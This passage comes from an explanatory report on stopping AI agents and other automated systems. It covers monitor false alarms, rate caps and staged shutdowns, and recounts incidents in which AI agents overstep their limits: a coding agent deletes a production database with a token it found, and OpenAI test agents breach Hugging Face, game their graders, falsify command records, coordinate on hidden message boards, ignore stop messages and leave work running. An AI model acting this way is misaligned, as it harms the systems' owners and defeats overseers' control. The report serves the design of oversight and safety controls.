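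Halting the router did not undo the trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it held in others. Its loss came from these positions, which count as actions already committed in the stopping-time sum.

Knight had a limit that could have prevented most of this. The account where the positions collected had a $2 million ceiling, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average pace, a connected limit would have tripped within about a second. Elsewhere in the firm, some of one trading group's strategies already halted automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

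US rules at the time required brokers to block orders that would take them past preset capital limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The SEC also criticised the firm for responding too narrowly to an earlier error. In October 2011 one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

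### Automatic triggers and false alarms

An automatic trigger raises an alarm or stops the system when a program detects a preset condition. Some triggers track a quantity, such as money spent in the past hour. Others use a monitor that judges each action separately and may itself be an AI model. A monitor can check every action at any hour, but even a small error rate produces many false alarms when dangerous actions are rare.

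Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it catches nine dangerous actions and misses one. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags, then:

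*share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)*

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*. The table applies the formula to the same million actions.

| Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | about 1,000 | 1% |
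| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

With the original monitor, someone has to sort the real alarms from the false ones. If each takes five minutes to check, 1,009 alarms take about 84 hours, which would keep more than ten people busy for an eight-hour shift. They would find a real problem about once in every 112 alarms. Staying attentive would be hard, and staff can leave messages unread when they do not expect them to matter, as happened with Knight's emails.

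A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but usually misses more of the dangerous actions. A company can instead run a slower, more careful check on only what the monitor flags. Suppose this check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones. That leaves about ten false alarms and eight true ones a day, which one person could handle. The monitor and the check have to make different mistakes, though. If both are AI models with the same blind spots, the check may dismiss the cases where the company most needs a second opinion.

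Some conditions give few false alarms because the program compares the system's output with a known fact. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. If a router has bought many times more shares than customers ordered, it is malfunctioning, and a program can detect this by subtracting one number from the other. A similar check works for agents that pay invoices, because the payments should match the approved invoices, but there is rarely such a clear test for agents that write documents or negotiate with suppliers.

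### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their monitors

OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

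Under this rule, OpenAI's responders must pause the agents unless they have a reason to let them continue. Knight's router, by contrast, kept trading until someone found a reason to disconnect it. The rule also limits how long people can spend deciding. According to Axios, however, staff still carry out the pause, so somebody has to respond to the alert. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

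Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on when the alert comes. If the 200 agents in the earlier example were already doing harm, they would take 180,000 actions in that time. An alert during their preparations would leave much more time to stop them before they did harm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a half-hour delay would hardly have mattered. But this is the company's own assessment of an incident it had already studied, and warning signs are easier to recognise when the attack is already known.

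Anthropic published results from tests of its own monitoring in a report on the risks of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour overall. In one test, Anthropic ran the monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks every time, caught 12 in only some runs, and never caught the other 20.

These results are worse than an average of 50% might suggest, because 20 of the 40 attacks in Anthropic's test escaped all ten runs of the monitor. If the monitor had a 50% chance of catching each attack on every run, and the runs were independent, only about one attack in a thousand would escape all ten. Running the same monitor again therefore does little against the attacks it is worst at detecting, and a different kind of check would probably help more.

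The simulated attacks were deliberate sabotage, so the results do not show how well the monitoring would catch an accidental mistake. Axios also does not give a false-alarm rate for either company, so readers cannot work out how many alarms staff have to examine for each real one. The research nonprofit METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic has since patched some of them.

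### Whether automatic stops can keep up

A program could stop the agents much sooner than the stopping-time calculation assumes. If it detects the trouble and halts all 200 agents within one second, 100 harmful actions get through instead of 10,000. Computers already make decisions at this speed, and a limit connected to Knight's router would have needed no human judgement on the day.

Halting every agent at each alarm is impractical if false alarms are frequent. Two hundred agents that each act every two seconds take 8.64 million actions a day. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of those actions raises 8,640 false alarms a day, or one every ten seconds. Even if restarting the agents took only a minute, they would run for about ten seconds at a time and then be stopped for sixty. The needless stops might also do harm, and the company would soon disable the trigger.

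To limit needless full stops to one a month, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 260 million, far fewer than the one in a thousand assumed here. Making the monitor faster would not reduce false alarms.

Automatic stops become more practical if an alarm doesn't halt everything. The program could hold only the flagged action until a second check is complete. Each of the 200 agents would have about 43 actions held a day. If the second check took 20 seconds, each agent would lose about 14 minutes a day, or 1% of its time, which most companies could probably accept.

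The kill switch could respond to bursts of alarms. The monitor normally raises about six false alarms a minute across the 200 agents. Suppose the switch halts everything once it counts 30 alarms within a minute. If false alarms are independent, they would almost never reach that number by chance. If a faulty instruction suddenly made every action harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions would raise about 90 alarms a second and reach the threshold almost at once.

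However, false alarms are not always independent. A software update that changed how all the agents work could produce a burst of them and halt everything unnecessarily. The threshold would also miss an agent that did one terrible thing, because one alarm out of 30 would not trigger the stop. Automatic stops can therefore act fast enough against a flood of harmful actions, such as Knight's, if they are triggered by the number of suspicious actions rather than by each one. To prevent a single destructive action, the system has to block or delay the action itself.

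### A database gone in nine seconds

PocketOS is a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, on April 24, 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the product used for testing, when it deleted the production database, which customers were using.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab recounts on the blog of Railway, the company that hosted the database, that the agent had found a long-lived access token in a file. The token allowed it to delete a storage volume in production, and the agent used it to send a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the service commands. Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the database, so one request deleted both. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database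 in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours.

Someone watching the agent would have had about nine seconds to see what it was doing, realise that it had left the test environment, and reach a stop control. An expert who was already worried might have managed that, but nobody could rely on it, and a 30-minute decision period would have been useless. Once Railway had accepted the request, stopping the agent would not have saved the data.

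The deletion counts as one harmful action in the stopping-time calculation, so cutting the stopping time from 30 minutes to 30 seconds would not have changed the result. A monitor could have prevented the deletion only by checking the request before it went out, and might still have let the request through.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have worked, but it didn't apply to the API, which the agent used. When a person deleted a volume through the dashboard, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The API deleted it immediately, because customers' automated scripts relied on commands running as soon as they were sent.

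Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. If the delay had already covered the API, there would have been almost two days left to reverse the deletion.

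### Limits that have to work before any stop

Rate caps, delays on irreversible actions and spending ceilings limit the damage even when nobody has noticed that something is wrong. They need to be in place before the agent starts work, and the agent must have no permission to change them.

A rate cap limits how many wrong actions agents can take each second before a stop takes effect. If each of the 200 agents may make only one payment a minute, together they can make at most about 3.3 payments a second. A stop that takes 100 seconds lets through about 330 wrong payments instead of 10,000, and one that takes 30 minutes lets through 6,000 instead of 180,000. The cap should apply to actions that can do harm, since slowing down an agent that is only reading documents delays its work and protects little. A cap would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent needed only one request.

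Delaying when an action becomes final protects against single actions, as long as the delay is longer than the time needed to notice and halt the agent. A ten-minute delay does not help an operator who needs 30 minutes. Even 48 hours can be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening and the office is closed for the weekend, the deletion becomes final at six on Sunday, before anyone there has seen it. Notifying the owner when the delay begins would help, provided the owner does not receive so many notices that they miss this one.

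The delay also has to apply to every route to the same action. Railway's original arrangement protected people but not programs, which act quickly and don't read warnings. If the agent's own token can cancel the delay or empty the recycle bin, the agent can bypass the protection. A delay would defeat the purpose of using an agent for urgent work, such as a trade whose price is about to change.

A spending ceiling limits the total loss however long the stop takes, but only if it blocks actions before they happen. Knight Capital's main monitoring tool measured positions only after the trades had gone through. The ceiling also has to count outstanding commitments. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they did not count orders waiting to execute. An agent could similarly appear to be under its limit while it had a hundred unpaid bookings under way.

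Separate ceilings for each agent add up. If 200 agents may each spend $1,000, a fault that affects all of them can cost $200,000. The US market rule therefore requires brokers to set limits for the whole firm as well as for each customer. Agents can still exceed a combined ceiling if the program is slow to update the total. If they together spend $5,000 a second and the program updates the total every ten seconds, they can exceed the ceiling by $50,000 before the block takes effect.

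Exceptions can make a limit useless when it is needed. Knight had a control that rejected orders priced too far from the market, but it did not cover pre-market customer orders for the opening auction. All 212 orders that set off Power Peg were of this kind.

Caps and ceilings do not catch harmful actions that cost nothing and happen only once. An agent can send a customer list to the wrong address in a single message. Holding outgoing messages for a few minutes may give someone time to cancel the mistaken one, but once the recipient has read the list, no one can take it back. It is safer to keep information that sensitive out of the agent's reach, or to require a person's approval before it leaves the company.

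## Stopping many agents or copies at once

A kill switch for a single agent either works or fails, but one for a large group can also stop nearly all the agents and leave a few running. Such partial failures become more likely as the group grows.

### The chance that every agent halts

Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents, and each halts with a probability of 99.9% when the stop command goes out. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so one agent's failure to halt does not make another's more likely. The chance that all 1,200 halt is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,200 times, or about 30%. On average, 1.2 agents keep running. For *n* agents that each halt with probability *p*:

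- *chance that all halt = pⁿ*
- *average number still running = n(1 − p)*

| Number of agents | Chance that all halt, at 99.9% each | Average number still running | Failure rate allowed per agent for a 99% chance that all halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.01 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,200 | 30% | 1.2 | about 8 in a million |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 10 | about 1 in a million |

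Making each stop that dependable would be very hard, and it is usually easier to check which agents are still running and resend the command. If missing the first command does not make an agent more likely to miss the second, only one in a million keeps running after both, and the chance that all 1,200 halt rises to 99.9%. But an agent that missed the first command because it runs on a machine the switch does not reach will miss the second too. The operator also needs a count of running agents that does not rely on the agents' own reports.

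Failures often have a shared cause, and then these figures no longer hold. Suppose one server sends the stop command to all 1,200 agents, the server is down 0.1% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong. Each agent still has a 99.9% chance of halting, and the average number still running is still 1.2, but now all the agents halt together except for the 0.1% of the time when none do. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several safeguards together.

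The shared server is better if a single surviving agent could do most of the damage. If the damage grows with the number of survivors, the company may prefer to split the agents into 12 groups of 100, each with its own stop server. The chance that at least one group keeps running is then about 1.2%, but all 1,200 agents keep running only if all 12 servers fail at once. This should almost never happen unless the servers share something, such as a network connection or a faulty software update.

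### Agents that start other agents

If agents can start others, their number may grow even if the switch works every time. Suppose a program ends ten agents a second, and each running agent starts a new one every minute. At first the 1,200 agents start 20 new ones a second, twice as many as the program ends, so the group keeps growing. It would shrink only if there were fewer than 600 agents.

The operator should therefore block new launches first, then end the existing agents. With launches blocked, the same program would end all 1,200 agents in two minutes. The block has to cover every place where an agent can start another, including outside cloud accounts. If it misses one and a single agent survives there, doubling every ten minutes would produce more than a thousand agents in 100 minutes.

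A list of running agents also goes out of date while the program works through it. One solution is to make every new agent run under its parent's account, so that closing the account cuts off the parent and all its descendants, listed or not. This fails if an agent starts another using a login it found elsewhere.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR and Redwood both study AI safety. All times below are in UTC.

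OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran each agent in its own sandbox. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before the breach. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal server. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents overloaded the server, and the next day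 responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed the tests on July 7 with a rebuilt server. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the warnings could have triggered an earlier response.

By July 8, agents had reached the internet and set up a new message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests used it to post more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, and they looked for ways to fool the program that graded them. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems, and by the afternoon they were running commands on its servers. About 700 agents took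 part. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said they were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the grading worked.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably stopped them. The remaining agents continued the attack. That afternoon they took more credentials from Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions, and early on July 13 they downloaded private source code.

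Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real security alerts from noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses that had let the attacker in, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to get the agents locked out of a customer's sandbox they had been using as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on July 13. That was about 58 hours after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems.

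Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, agents had been attacking OpenAI's own systems. An alert reached its security staff at 12:03 on July 19, but they didn't begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule had covered this alert, staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

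On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. That was how OpenAI learned that the attack had come from its own test. Perez says tracing the source took four days, which is correct counting from the public disclosure. OpenAI identified the source a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and nine days after they first broke into its production systems.

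Besides ending the test runs, responders in the first hours of July 20 disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On July 29 they found and shut down one more saved version.

The account of OpenAI's response comes largely from OpenAI, because METR's inquiry did not cover it. METR's researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had far more material than they could read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and could not rule out that they were misled by the model, which had taken part in the attack.

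### What each party could have stopped

Several companies each controlled part of what the agents were using.

| Party | What it could halt | What could have continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All the agents, by ending their runs or withdrawing the models | Any programs the agents had left running on outside machines |
| Hugging Face | Access to its own servers and data | The agents, including their attack on OpenAI |
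| Modal or its customer | The sandbox the agents used as a base | The agents, which had another route to the internet |
| The outside storage service | The account where the agents kept data and tools | The agents, which could store files elsewhere |

Only OpenAI could halt the agents themselves. METR found that when Hugging Face revoked its credentials, some agents noticed they had lost access but kept running. One thought the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

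OpenAI had a chance to stop the June run before the July tests began, although this alone might not have prevented the attack. It halted the activity on July 5 and erased the message board, but agents had built another within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI notes that the research agents had trained while the earlier board existed. They may therefore have learned to look for one, and erasing the messages would not undo that.

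Work can also outlast the agent that began it. METR describes an agent with little of its computing budget left that sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to the newer agent. Stopping the first agent after the handover would have prevented very little of this work.

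Some agents also set up scripts to send information to the board after the agents had finished. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator control of OpenAI's server. Stopping a group of agents therefore requires freezing their shared files and messages and revoking any credentials they have collected.

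An operator could not have relied on the agents to pass a stop command along, because some of them ignored the messages the agents had developed for holding or vetoing work. Even if each agent passes the command on 99% of the time, it reaches the fifth agent in a chain only about 96% of the time. An agent might also deliberately hinder another's shutdown. It is safer to stop each agent from outside.

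The incident also suggests that failures to halt may not be independent. The agents shared their discoveries, and a technique for falsifying the record of their own commands spread to about 7% of those METR studied. A way around a stop control could spread the same way, so stop drills should include agents working as a team, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues.

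### Withdrawing the model

When many agents use the same hosted model, its provider can stop them all from choosing new actions by refusing their calls, without knowing where they are running. This also works on agents that other agents have started, as long as they use the same model and can't switch to another. If several cloud companies serve the model, each has to refuse the calls.

An open-weight model can run without contacting its developer. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are in files on the user's computer. The developer could add a check that prevents the model from running without permission, but anyone who has the files can remove the check. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when the developer asks, 100 people still have copies and can make more.

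Hugging Face benefited from this independence during its investigation. It first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. At that point Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. If the attacker's model had been open-weight, Hugging Face would have had no provider to ask for a shutdown.

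A model that could copy itself to other machines would make the problem worse. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that small models could do many of the steps needed to spread across household devices. Only stronger models completed the whole process, in simplified tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic has not shown autonomous spread across real devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into deliberately vulnerable, undefended machines and install a working open-weight model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs where it did not refuse, although it was copying another model's weights and not its own.

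If a model did spread like this, somebody would have to find and disable every copy. A licence check in the chips might stop some of them, but not those on devices without the check.

### A universal switch or many local ones

Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security thinks a universal off-switch is close to impossible. The Indian Express (2026) reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. One reason it gives is that data centres have backup systems to keep work going through an outage, whereas a kill switch needs the work to stop. Competing AI companies would also have to coordinate, and agents might pool what they know to disable the switch.

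These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could stop all AI systems at once. Open-weight models alone probably rule it out, since nobody knows where all the copies are. But most organisations need to stop only the agents they run themselves, and a switch that does this is valuable even if other people's agents keep running.

Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should make an inventory of their agents and divide them into small groups, which they can manage with the controls that cloud platforms already provide. This also makes it easier to see which group has failed to halt.

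The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and several companies' systems, but stopping it did not require a universal switch. The agents were all running in OpenAI's tests, using models that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could have stopped them at any time with a local switch, had it known it needed to. However, the saved version that turned up on July 29 shows how easily even the company running the agents can overlook something.

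## When stopping does harm, and how a system is restarted

Stopping OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have done the company little harm beyond spoiling a test. But a sudden stop can itself cause harm when a system keeps something dangerous under control or does work that people rely on.

### Why a chemical plant stops in a fixed order

A reactor that produces heat needs pumps to carry the heat away. If someone cut the power to the whole plant, the pumps would stop while the reaction continued, and the rising pressure could burst the vessel. Operators therefore stop the parts of the plant in a fixed order, which is called a sequenced shutdown. Typically they stop feeding in raw material, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, release the remaining pressure through a safe outlet, and only then cut the power. Similarly, a category 1 stop keeps the power to a single machine on until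 the machine has stopped, then cuts it.

Plants also have an automatic version, called a safety instrumented system. It operates valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement such as pressure crosses a threshold. Perez describes it as one of several layers of protection, with relief valves and physical containment in case it fails. He adds that US law lets an operator wind work down safely even when a court halts a workplace over an imminent danger.

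Stopping one part of a system can overload another. On June 10, 1999, a valve on a petrol pipeline in Washington State closed. Pressure built up behind it, and the pipe burst about 23 miles upstream, in Bellingham. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2002), the control computers had stopped responding, so the controller did not promptly recognise the rupture and restarted the pipeline. About 237,000 gallons of petrol escaped, and the resulting fire killed three people. The valve was not the main cause, because a construction crew had damaged the pipe years earlier, and investigators found that an undamaged pipe would probably have withstood the pressure.

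### A car that moved and cars that stood still

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, two of which left out what happened after the impact.

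*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing of the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. It came to rest after 8.8 seconds because its software had detected that a wheel was slipping. If the software hadn't detected this, the taxi might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet.

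The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. A car is usually safer at the kerb than in traffic. But according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise also reports that a mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

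On December 20, 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars obstructed traffic in San Francisco by standing still after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

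*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA says over 1,500 cars stalled, but this is probably a count of stoppages, since Waymo's local fleet was about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

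Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have needed at least a remote operator's approval before it moved again. Waymo's cars blocked the road because they were waiting for remote staff. His advice still makes sense after a collision, which is rare, but a power cut affects many cars at once. Suppose 20 operators each answer two requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators its fleet has.

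Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. A switch that froze every car where it stood would have made the blockage worse. Waymo can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a power outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without first requesting confirmation.

### Payments and database changes cut off halfway

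An agent that pays invoices sends the bank a payment order and then marks the invoice as paid. If someone halts it between these steps, the money goes out but the company's records still show an unpaid invoice. After a restart, the agent may pay it again. Reversing the steps doesn't help, because a halt could then leave an invoice marked as paid when no money has gone out.

The usual solution is to record the payment under a unique reference number before sending it. After a halt, the program finds any payment without a recorded outcome and checks with the bank whether it went through. If the program has to resend the payment, it uses the same reference number so the bank can ignore a duplicate. The harness should assign the number, because a model that rewrites the request each time may generate a new one.

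A program can group several database changes into a transaction, and the database then makes either all of them or none. If an agent moving stock between warehouses stops after subtracting 50 boxes from the first but before adding them to the second, the database cancels the subtraction.

Large jobs, however, often run as many separate transactions. Suppose an agent is converting a million customer records to a new format, 1,000 at a time, and someone halts it after 400 batches. Each finished batch is intact, but 600,000 records are still in the old format, and a program that expects a single format will misread some of the records. The agent's harness needs to record which batches are complete so that staff can finish the job or reverse it. A transaction also rarely covers two companies' systems. If an agent is halted after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, someone has to cancel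 the flight.

### When to press

Whoever holds the switch has to weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of carrying on. A simple rule is to stop if:

*probability of harm × loss × share of the loss that a stop would prevent > cost of stopping*

Suppose a suspected fault could cause a $50 million loss. A stop would prevent 80% of it, or $40 million, but would cost $2 million. Dividing $2 million by $40 million gives 5%, so the stop is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 5%.

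Someone who follows this rule will often stop the system needlessly. When the probability is just above 5%, about 19 stops in 20 will turn out to be needless, even though each was the right decision at the time. A company that reprimands staff for needless stops therefore encourages them to wait for much stronger evidence than the rule requires.

Waiting also makes the stop less useful. If an hour's investigation reduces the share of the harm that a stop can prevent from 80% to 20%, the threshold for stopping rises from 5% to 20%.

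A cheaper, partial stop can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of loss. Suppose that blocking only outgoing payments costs $100,000 and prevents half the loss, which makes it worthwhile above a probability of 0.4%. Stopping everything would prevent another $15 million but cost another $1.9 million, which is worthwhile only above about 13%. If the probability is between 0.4% and 13%, the operator should therefore block only payments, and if it is higher, the operator should stop everything.

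The probability is the least reliable part of the calculation, since in a new kind of incident it may be little more than a guess. A rough guess is often enough, though. If the estimate is 30% and the threshold is 5%, stopping would still be right even if the estimate were nearly six times too high. The formula also includes only financial losses, so it is sensible to stop at a lower probability than it gives when people could die or the company could go out of business.

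### Why dependence makes people slower to stop

As more work comes to rely on an AI service, stopping it costs more. If the stop in the example cost $20 million, the threshold would be 50%. If it cost more than $40 million, stopping would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain.

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt business workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are at greater risk, because they are likely to depend on the same models. People may hesitate to press the switch even longer than the rule suggests, because they may be blamed for an outage that everyone notices and get no credit for the loss they prevented.

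The harm can also outlast the stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

A manual fallback reduces the harm done by stopping a system. If accounts staff can still pay urgent invoices by hand, stopping the agent delays other payments but doesn't leave key suppliers unpaid. Staff need to practise this, or they will be slow when the agent is stopped. Barlet also advises companies not to depend on a single AI provider. But the agents should not be able to switch providers themselves, or they could keep running after a stop.

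### The switch as a target

Anyone who can trigger a provider's kill switch can shut down every customer who depends on that provider. An attacker could do this to cause damage, or threaten to do it to extort money.

People already misuse much simpler stop controls. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious activations of emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. But hiding a control to prevent misuse can put people in danger. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

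An AI agent may also obey the wrong person. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges on the instructions of a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers can also exploit automatic triggers. If a system halts everything after 30 alarms in a minute, anyone who can set off that many alarms that quickly can shut it down.

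Attackers may also want to disable the stop. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state.

### Safer designs and the time they take

Each of the following designs makes a stop less harmful or harder to misuse, but most of them delay it.

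| Design | What it helps prevent | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Staged stop | Half-finished work and dangerous releases | Seconds for most software, sometimes hours for a plant |
| Defined safe state | A halt in a dangerous position | The time needed to reach that state, such as clearing a junction |
| Manual fallback | Loss of an essential service | None if staff are ready, otherwise the time to hand over the work |
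| Confirmation by several people | Misuse and mistaken wide stops | The time needed to reach them |

A staged stop for the invoice agent should immediately block new payments. The harness should also stop calling the model at this point, so that a misbehaving agent cannot take other actions before it is shut down. The harness could then have 30 seconds to record what happened to the payments already sent. After that, the switch would revoke the agent's credentials and end its process, even if the records were incomplete. Without a time limit, a fault in the record-keeping could keep the agent running indefinitely.

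Confirmation protects against a single stolen login, but the people who confirm may be hard to reach. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, independently of the others. If two named people must both agree, the chance that the stop goes ahead in that time is 81%. It rises to about 97% if any two out of three can agree, and to 99.9% if any one of the three can act alone. In five minutes, the 200 faulty agents in the earlier example can take 30,000 harmful actions.

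A reasonable policy lets one person stop a small group of agents immediately and requires a second person only for a stop that would affect many customers. The first person can contain the most dangerous activity while waiting for the second.

### What has to happen before a restart

A system that has stopped may not stay safe. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept pressurized. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where 47 people died. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules on securing trains after they have stopped. Securing an AI agent likewise means revoking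 its credentials and disabling any automatic restart, as well as ending its process.

Equipment on standby needs watching too. According to the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, a distillation column in Mississippi exploded in 2002 after standing idle for five weeks. Leaking steam had kept heating the chemicals left inside.

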